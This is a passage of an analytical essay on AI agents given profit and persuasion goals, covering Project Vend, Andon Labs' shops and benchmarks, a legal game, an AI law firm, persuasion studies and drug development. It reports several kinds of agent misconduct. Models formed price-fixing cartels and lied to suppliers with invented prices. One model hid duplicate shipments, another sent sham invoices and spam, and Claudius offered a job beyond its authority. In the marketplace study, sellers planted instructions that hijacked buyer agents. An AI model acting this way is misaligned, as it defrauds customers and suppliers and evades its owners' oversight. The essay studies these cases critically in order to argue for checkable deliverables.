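Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

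Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts were a proxy for generosity to customers, and the generosity shifted to refunds and store credits, which the proxy didn't measure.

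People still had to correct the improved shop's mistakes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a job as a guard at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-up. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

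Project Vend gave a general-purpose model a world-directed instruction to make money running a shop. The model had not been trained on profits or as a shopkeeper. Anthropic suspects that many of its mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the model had learned to please whoever was typing, and the instruction to make money didn't displace that goal. The project is therefore poor evidence about what a system trained on profit would do. Anthropic suggested that developers could later use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions. That training would be output-directed only if a judge decided which decisions were sound before the money came in.

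### A shop and a café with AI managers

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent named Luna. The company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and given Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the only conditions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although the founders didn't expect the shop to do well. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time.

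The agent designed the logo, chose the stock of books, candles and art prints, and interviewed and hired two employees. It controls the bank account, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, prices and staff rota. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in the agent's voice, it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and refers unclear or strategic ones to a "Board". People signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

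Luna's early mistakes were mostly clerical. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and puts the loss in the opening weeks at $13,000. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

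The founders were right. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), drawing on two other German outlets, reports that a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic to use its model. One book that normally sells for $25 was priced at $48.

These figures probably understate the loss. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the model ($20,000) come to $57,500, but a fall of $40,000 plus revenue of $20,000 implies total spending of only about $60,000. That would leave about $2,500 for two employees' wages, the furniture and all the stock, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from elsewhere. The result is also weak evidence about the agent, because people had agreed to the rent, and revenue of about $4,000 a month would not cover it even if staff, stock and software were free.

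Luna also had trouble managing staff. By August one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and dismissed the employee only after a reminder, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. etailment adds that Andon Labs had to step in several times because the agent didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees paid attention to it.

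The company's café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, had a similar experience. PC Gamer reports that Mona was efficient at arranging utilities, permits and job advertisements, but it sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, which left the café without sandwiches. It also often messaged the baristas outside working hours. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a software vendor's summary, the café lost $6,000 while Mona ran on Google's Gemini model, which Andon then replaced with a GPT model. Cafés normally lose money in their opening months, so the figure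 would be more informative alongside a human manager's results at a nearby café.

### Scores in dollars

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Each simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions say that the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. This is a world-directed objective, though the world is a small simulation.

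Scores have risen quickly. The figures are averages of five runs, from the leaderboard as it stood in September 2026.

| Model | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

Every model faces the same setup, so these gains come from the models. Andon found that the best ones kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

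The score counts only what reaches the bank account by the last day. An agent gains nothing from refunding an unhappy customer on day 364, because the test ends before the customer's goodwill could bring in any money. ZenML's summary lists collusion, lying and power-seeking among the behaviours Andon has seen in its projects. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing. According to etailment, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests. If that holds generally, buyers who select agents by profit will tend to get ruthless ones, even if no developer intends it.

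As in any sandbox, a model in the simulation can recognise that it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth for this reason. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly right, since the designers do make suppliers cheat and fail. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how it would run a real machine. According to ZenML, Andon has responded by copying its real businesses into simulations, which keeps the details realistic and lets researchers repeat the same situation.

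AI agents have done much worse with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think of their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. All fifteen companies lost money, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of machine-written summaries, reports that each company started with $1,000 and that the trial lasted 77 hours.

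| Developer of the model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $256 |

The averages follow from the losses on Andon's page and match SnipVote's, although SnipVote wrongly states in one summary that only Anthropic's model earned any revenue. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by spending nothing on advertising and selling nothing. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all fifteen on this score. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the trial mostly measures who spent least. A result is a good target only when enough time has passed for it to reflect the quality of the work, which may take years for a new company.

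Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows what agents may try when they earn no legitimate money. The company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None of them earned anything. Some agents slept most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. A judge who read any of these invoices before it went out would have stopped it, because no customer had ordered the work.

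### What made the difference

Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the staff, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic judged that forcing the agent to follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they became realistic. Anthropic described this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters". Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, though employees had grown tired of haggling too.

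Anthropic thinks the AI manager, which had more authority and a sharper focus on profit, may have done more harm than good. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A separate agent that designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. This gives some support to Drexler's preference for limited services.

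None of this evidence compares a more autonomous agent with a less autonomous one running the same business. Andon Market gave its agent more freedom than Claudius had and lost more money, but it also had rent and wages to pay. The safest conclusion is that the reported improvements came from better models and written procedures, since no experiment has yet shown that wider authority contributed. On Vending-Bench 2, better models alone have been enough to improve results, though the simulation supplies the tools and the basic business idea.

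A procedure like Anthropic's is a small policy that a person can read and approve. But a written policy helps only if something enforces it. Luna forgot its own attendance rules, and Claudius resumed discounts after it said it would stop them. A checkout program that rejects any price below cost enforces the rule without relying on an agent's memory.

### What an owner could have approved

An owner could have caught most of the reported mistakes by looking at an ordinary business document.

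| What went wrong | Deliverable | What the owner would check |
|---|---|---|
| 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Weekly purchase order | Whether the café can use each item |
| Nobody at work on the opening day | Staff rota | A name beside every opening hour, and the legal limits on shifts |
| $48 for a $25 book | Price list | The price other shops charge |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Pricing rule, which the checkout enforces | The minimum margin |
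| Discounts for anyone who asked | Discount policy | Who qualifies, and a monthly limit |
| A contract to fix the price of onions | Draft contract | Whether it is legal, with a lawyer's help |

If this took the owner of Andon Market an hour a week and her time were worth $100 an hour, it would cost $5,200 a year. The AI model costs about $4,000 a month. She would also lose little speed. If the average purchase is $25, the shop's $20,000 comes from 800 purchases in five months, or about five a day. The shop would need about 44 days with each display to distinguish an increase to six a day clearly from chance. An agent that revised its displays every hour would mostly be reacting to noise, and a person who reads one report a month could easily keep up.

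She could not have learned from the documents whether people in that neighbourhood want candles and art prints from a shop that an AI manages. She could learn that only from customers, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a newspaper's account of a visit, has the phrase "No Customers" in its headline. She could still handle this slow feedback herself by reading the quarterly accounts and deciding whether to change the range or give up the lease. The agent would supply options and would not need to be scored on profit.

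Customer messages are harder to turn into deliverables, because they arrive all day and people expect an answer within minutes. An owner who approved every reply would be doing the shopkeeper's job herself, so she would have to rely on policies, such as a refund limit above which the agent must ask her. But many people who wrote to Claudius were looking for ways around its rules. Once employees got bored with asking for discounts, they moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below market value. A policy may therefore not cover what customers think of after the owner approves it.

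## Tasks whose value depends on how opponents respond

Employees looked for ways around Claudius's rules mostly for fun, but opponents in lawsuits, auctions and financial markets look for weaknesses for a living. The value of a brief, bid or trade therefore depends on what they do. Suppose a builder can do a job for €60,000 and the client will take the lowest bid. A bid of €75,000 earns the builder €15,000 if the only rival bids €80,000, and nothing if the rival bids €70,000. The bid is the same document in both cases, so an evaluator who reads it on delivery can't tell from it which amount the builder will earn.

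### A value that no opponent can reduce

A small game shows what a judge can still measure. Suppose a claimant has time at a short hearing to press only one of two arguments, X or Y, and the defence has time to prepare an answer to only one. The table gives the claimant's winnings in thousands of euros. The game is zero-sum because the defence loses whatever the claimant wins.

| | Defence prepares for X | Defence prepares for Y |
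|---|---|---|
| Claimant argues X | 2 | 6 |
| Claimant argues Y | 5 | 3 |

A claimant who always argues X will soon face defences prepared for X and win 2, and one who always argues Y will win 3. Suppose instead that the claimant chooses at random each time and argues X with probability p. The average winnings are

2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p if the defence prepares for X

6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p if the defence prepares for Y

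The smaller of the two averages is largest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/3, where both are 4. So a claimant who rolls a die and argues X only on a one or a two wins 4 on average whatever the defence does. The defence can hold the claimant to 4 by preparing for each argument half the time, so no other rule guarantees more. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a guaranteed value of this kind.

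Suppose the claimant learns that this defence prepares for X 80% of the time. Arguing X wins 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 on average and arguing Y wins 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, so the claimant should always argue Y unless the defence notices and prepares for Y, in which case the claimant wins only 3. Always arguing Y is worth that risk only if the claimant is more than 62.5% sure that the defence hasn't noticed. The claimant could also try to influence what the defence prepares for. Letters that hint at argument X might lead the defence to prepare for it every time, and arguing Y would then win 5.

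The guaranteed value is therefore a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the actual opponent. A judge can calculate it at delivery from the options open to each side, so an output-directed objective can use it. To win more than 4, a system has to model the person it faces, and scoring it on its winnings also gives it a reason to mislead that person.

The standard applies to the claimant's rule for producing briefs, not to a single brief. A brief that argues X could win as little as 2, yet the best rule produces such a brief a third of the time. Lawyers can often avoid this problem by pleading both arguments, one as a fallback. A harder problem is that nobody can list every reply a defence might make, or what each would cost. A firm can instead ask a colleague or a second AI system to attack a draft, and score the draft by how well it survives the strongest attack they find. AlphaGo's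 games against itself worked in a similar way, but the rules of Go define every legal reply. A brief can score too well if the attacker misses a strong reply.

Under some contest rules, the best move doesn't depend on what the opponent does. If the client pays the winning builder the amount of the second-lowest bid, the builder's best bid is its true cost, €60,000, whatever the rival bids. A higher bid could lose a profitable job, and a lower one could win the job at a loss. A judge who knows the builder's costs can then grade the bid as soon as it is submitted.

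### A lawsuit, stage by stage

Courts don't make opponents irrelevant, but a reviewer can still check a good part of the work at each stage of a lawsuit.

| Stage | What a judge can check on delivery | What depends on the other side or the court |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading: the claimant sets out the facts and legal grounds | Whether it covers every point the law requires, matches the invoices and meets the time limit | Whether the defendant pays, denies the debt or makes a counterclaim |
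| Discovery: each side hands over relevant documents | Whether the requests cover the disputed facts, and whether a sample of the skipped files contains anything relevant | What the other side has, and whether it hands everything over |
| Brief: written legal argument | Whether the cited cases exist and support the point, and whether it answers the obvious objections | Which objections the other side raises and which the court accepts |
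| Settlement: the parties bargain | Whether an offer is better for the client than the expected result of a trial | The most or least that the opponent would accept |
| Trial | The order of the documents and the planned questions | What the witnesses say and what the judge asks |

The small game fits settlement least well, because both sides can gain from settling. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning £7,000 and would spend £1,000 on the trial, so going to court is worth £3,200 to them. The defendant agrees about the odds and would spend £1,500, so expects to lose £5,700. Any payment between those sums leaves both better off. A reviewer can tell on delivery that offers of £3,300 and £5,600 are both better for the claimant than a trial, but can't tell whether the defendant would agree to the higher one until the defendant responds. A negotiating system scored on the final sum would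 gain by making the defendant less confident of winning, and invented evidence would do that as well as real evidence.

Legal costs are often large compared with the sum in dispute. Entrepreneur UK's *The £12bn SME justice gap*, a promotional article about a new legal clinic, cites Federation of Small Businesses research in which the average small firm's latest dispute was worth £18,000 and cost about £17,000 to resolve.

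At trial, a lawyer has seconds to choose the next question for a witness, and the best choice depends on the last answer. A reviewer can therefore approve a list of questions beforehand, but not the cross-examination.

### AI in court

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses collect unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. It acts only with the client's approval at each step, and it can't propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces.

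Garfield's first reported win at trial came in 2026, when Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, a blog post from another law firm, the system wrote the letter before the claim, prepared the claim, answered a counterclaim, drafted four witness statements, and assembled the documents for trial. Notus' *Abogado de IA gana por primera vez un caso judicial*, a Mexican news report, adds that she paid about £400 for the first letter and starting proceedings, that her opponent had lawyers, and that the hearing lasted three hours. A human barrister argued the case, because an AI system may not represent a party in court. He said the case depended on whether a spoken agreement existed and what its terms were.

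Garfield's division of labour closely matches the table. The system produced the documents, the client approved each step, and a person handled the part that depended on live answers. The client held the world-directed objective, and nothing reported suggests that anyone trained the system on court results. One win is weak evidence of quality. Garfield says that clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, roughly £800 per claim. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those debtors would have paid after an ordinary letter.

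Other people use general chatbots for the same work. SlashGear's *Free Legal Advice From ChatGPT Actually Helped A Man Win* describes Rafal Goral, an English driver who contested a £100 parking charge. He had ChatGPT draft a reply to each letter he received, and later his defence. He turned down an offer to settle for £60. In September 2026, weeks before the hearing, he learned that the case was over and he owed nothing. The parking company hasn't explained why, so the result is weak evidence that the letters worked. The same article cites a study by the legal charity JUSTICE, in which about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help. *Navigating Rising AI Use In Pro Se Employment Suits* (Cuttino, 2026) describes dismissed employees in the United States who produce a polished complaint within seconds.

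A reader could have caught the best-known failures before filing. In 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals sanctioned a man after finding problems with six of the eight citations in his AI-written brief, including two to cases that didn't exist. Lawyers make the same mistake. Slaughter and May's post reports that the large firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court that year by relying on an AI system's search results, then referred itself to its regulator.

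### Agents that trade with other agents

Researchers can study opponents more systematically in simulated markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, had some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each test five times. A purchase was worth twice the average price of what the customer wanted, but only if it met every requirement. The customer's gain was that value, if any, minus the price paid.

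When the researchers gave the shopping agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. Agents did worse when they had to search, and worse still when the search returned more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Across the models, they chose it 60–100% of the time and the third offer almost never, giving fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A seller who spent an hour improving an offer would usually lose to one who sent a worse offer immediately. The value of a seller's trick also depended on the buyer's model. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented reviews or planted instructions for the AI in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude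 Sonnet 4.5, but planted instructions often won every payment from weaker models such as GPT-4o. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may shop better. A reviewer checking a description on delivery could remove a fake award without knowing which buyers would believe it.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the models' machines stand side by side and the models can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances for three models, both alone and in competition.

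| Model | Alone (six runs) | Against the other two (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol and Grok had balances about a quarter lower in competition than alone, and Opus's was about an eighth lower. Opus trailed Grok by $1,300 alone but finished $164 ahead of it in competition, though four games are too few to make much of that lead.

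An earlier game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 shows how quickly a competitor can change what a price is worth. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

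Suppose three sellers agree to charge $2.15 for a bottle that costs them $1.50. Customers buy 90 bottles a day from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, so each seller earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If one seller cuts its price to $2.14, it earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day, more than any other price would earn it, until the others match the cut. Each then earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 a day, slightly less than under the agreement.

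### Agreements to keep prices high

Reported price-fixing between models varies a lot from one version to the next. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that pushed the price of bottled water up to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations, in which Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 agreements with rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, but rejected it each time and never took part.

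The models all had much the same job, so the instruction to make money did not determine how far a model would go in misconduct. The models knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers presented their findings more as individual observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Misconduct wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, the leader on the single-player test, never lied, according to Andon Labs, which counts against Petersson's remark about ruthless models.

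Pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating. In a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms compete on price in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices. They sustained these higher prices by responding to a rival's price cut with temporary cuts of their own, then gradually raising prices again. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models also charged more than competitive prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

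A judge who scores each price when it is set would miss the collusion, because $2.15 is an ordinary price for a bottle of water. Cartel emails are easy to recognise if someone reads them. If there are no emails, the judge has to test the pricing rule, for example by giving it a rival's price cut as input and checking whether it retaliates.

### Persuading people

Whether persuasion succeeds depends on how the listener responds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. AI moved people 4.6 points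 further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

Speed and message length seem to explain most of the gap between the AI and the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight more hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

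In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A system scored at the end of the conversation would get credit for changes of mind that mostly didn't last.

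The AI, which was instructed to supply information, won without a detailed model of each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to an individual's psychology helps much. This suggests a persuader can do well with a strategy that works on most people, as the claimant does with the die.

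Training on persuasion would still be risky, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people rarely noticed the difference. But nobody in these conversations argued the other side. In court, an opposing lawyer has every reason to look for false claims, and page limits would reduce the advantage of saying more.

### When there is no time to ask

A client loses little by approving each of Garfield's steps, because a defendant in England has at least 14 days to answer a claim. A trading program may have a few thousandths of a second to react to a price, and a ship's gun has seconds to hit an incoming missile. Drexler expects people to hand over tactical decisions like these. Some contests are fast only because of how people have set them up. In the simulated market, a restaurant owner who approved each offer would lose customers to quicker rivals, unless the market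 collected offers for an hour and showed them all at once.

When decisions must be made quickly, people have to approve the policy and its limits in advance. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after faulty software sent a flood of unintended orders. A cap on total orders could have stopped this early. But opponents can study limits and exploit them. If other traders work out that a program sells everything once its losses reach 5%, they may profit by pushing the price down far enough to trigger the sale.

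A guaranteed value is most useful for these tasks. By rolling the die, the claimant still wins 4 on average after the defence has read the rule, provided nobody sees the roll. A manager who approves a policy for unattended use against opponents should want to know how much it earns against an opponent who has read it.

### Winning within rules

Lawyers pursue a result against an opponent, and professional rules limit how they may do so. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a court or unlawfully hide evidence from the other side. A lawyer must also tell the court about a binding precedent against the client if the opponent has missed it. Bluffing about the lowest settlement a client would accept is usually allowed, because negotiators don't take such statements as fact.

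Andon Labs makes a similar distinction for its vending agents, treating a request for a low price as normal bargaining and an invented price history as a lie. Claude Opus 5.5 lied in this way when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results in an email as its previous distributor's prices. A judge could have compared the email with the purchase records and stopped it from being sent. With rules like this, a firm can aim to win and still judge each message when the agent delivers it.

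Rules can also raise the guaranteed value. Suppose the defence in the small game could destroy a document and leave the claimant with 1, whichever argument the claimant chose. The guarantee would fall from 4 to 1, and a rule that reliably prevented this would restore it. But rules can restrict the claimant too, and a ban on misleading letters reduces the claimant's winnings against the careless defence from 5 to 4.6.

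Such gains depend on enforcement. In court, each side has a reason to expose the other's breaches, and judges can punish them. In the vending game GPT-5.6 Sol complained about, the simulated management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Opus 5.5's refusals to collude suggest that training can supply some restraint without enforcement, but the restraint was inconsistent. The same model lied to suppliers and refused customers' refunds, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. Unlike the vending agents, Garfield has solicitors who could lose their licences, which gives them a reason to check a letter for false statements even when the false version would collect the debt.

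## Drug discovery and automated laboratories

A doctor who experiments on people without their consent can go to prison, but an AI system asked to cure cancer faces no such penalty. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a machine far more intelligent than people whose task is to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a person's body without harming the person. The goal as stated doesn't rule out stealing resources, filling the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to test treatments on them.

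The machine in this example understands its goal correctly, but the goal covers only the tumour and the patient. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system optimising only some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extreme values. Adding prohibitions one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the system switches to the next most effective method that nobody thought to forbid. If it may not kidnap test subjects, it might pay desperate people to take untested drugs.

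### One task or many

Drexler quotes this passage and replies that curing cancer is not one task. Biomedical research includes developing laboratory techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, reviewing rival proposals and treating patients. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do all of this. People already closely oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, often because the law requires it. So human oversight is "part of the task", and a system that skipped it would not have completed it. AI could improve this oversight, for example by describing each research proposal's likely effects on people or predicting which parts of a plan people would object to.

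The two arguments are compatible. Soares describes what could happen if somebody gave the whole goal to one powerful system, and Drexler argues that nobody needs to. But Drexler's appeal to the law is weaker than it looks, because the law binds the company and affects the system only if the system's objective or its overseers take account of it. An agent scored on getting a drug approved would have to give the regulator trial results but could falsify them, so the legal requirement works only as long as inspectors can detect false results.

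Taylor et al. (2016) consider a case between the two, in which researchers ask a system only for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, and reject one to build large numbers of robotic laboratories. They judge an output, the plan, and could easily reject the worst plans Soares mentions. Whether they can tell a good research plan from a bad one depends on how well early results predict a cure.

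### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development already divides the goal into deliverables, and at each stage somebody decides whether to continue.

| Stage | Deliverable | Who judges it | Proxy for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A protein to block or boost, with the evidence | The company's biologists | Genetic links to the disease, effects in cells and mice |
| Molecule | A compound that acts on the target | The company's chemists | How tightly it binds |
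| Safety tests | Results from cells and animals | Toxicologists, then the regulator | Toxicity in animals |
| Phase 1 | Trial in a few dozen people, usually healthy | The company and the regulator | Side effects and drug levels in the blood |
| Phase 2 | Trial in dozens or hundreds of patients | The company and the regulator | A biomarker (a measurable sign of the disease) or a short-term symptom |
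| Phase 3 | Larger trial against a placebo or existing treatment | The regulator | An endpoint, the measure of success chosen in advance |
| Application | The complete record | The regulator | All of the above |

The early proxies give some information about how a drug will do in people. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drug mechanisms with support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000) surveyed 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people and found that animal tests had shown 71% of the toxic effects. Tight binding shows that a molecule reaches its target, but the target may have little to do with the disease.

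For the clinical stages, the trade association BIO published success rates in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). About 52% of drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 28.9% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 57.8% from phase 3 to an application, and regulators approved 90.6% of applications. The chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches patients is therefore

0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 7.9%

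Some drugs stop for commercial reasons, so the rates partly measure companies' budgets.

These figures can be used to convert each trial result into a foresight score. Suppose an approved drug is worth €1 billion, ignoring the cost of the trials. A drug entering phase 1 is then worth €79 million on average, one that has passed phase 1 €151 million, and one that has passed phase 2 €524 million. Passing phase 2 raises the estimate most because phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether the drug affects the disease. A judge who sees only the molecule has to use the €79 million average, adjusted for any information from earlier proxies.

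A good result on a plausible biomarker can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) compared two of these drugs with a placebo, enrolling only patients whose heartbeat the drugs had successfully steadied. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

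### Protein shapes

AI has done best at a task early in this process, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The company DeepMind trained its program AlphaFold 2 mainly on shapes that laboratories had already measured. In 2020 the organisers of a regular contest compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with new measurements that the entrants hadn't seen, and its median score was about 92 out of 100. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted shapes.

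This objective is strictly output-directed. A judge aligns the predicted structure with the measured one and calculates the distance between them, and medical benefit doesn't affect the score. The program was still very useful, which supports Drexler's view that a bounded task can produce a lot of value. A predicted structure helps chemists design a molecule that fits the protein, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein will make patients better, which is where most drugs fail.

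### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-documented attempt to use AI to find both a drug's target and its molecule. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within three to four years. Insilico Medicine's software identified a protein called TNIK as the target, and other software generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to preclinical candidate (a molecule ready for formal safety testing) took roughly 18 months. The drug then passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the short timeline and a reported cost of about $150,000 are the industry's own figures.

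In the phase 2a trial, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and similar shares of patients in all four groups had side effects. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug. The encouraging result was in a secondary measure, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml among the 17 on the placebo.

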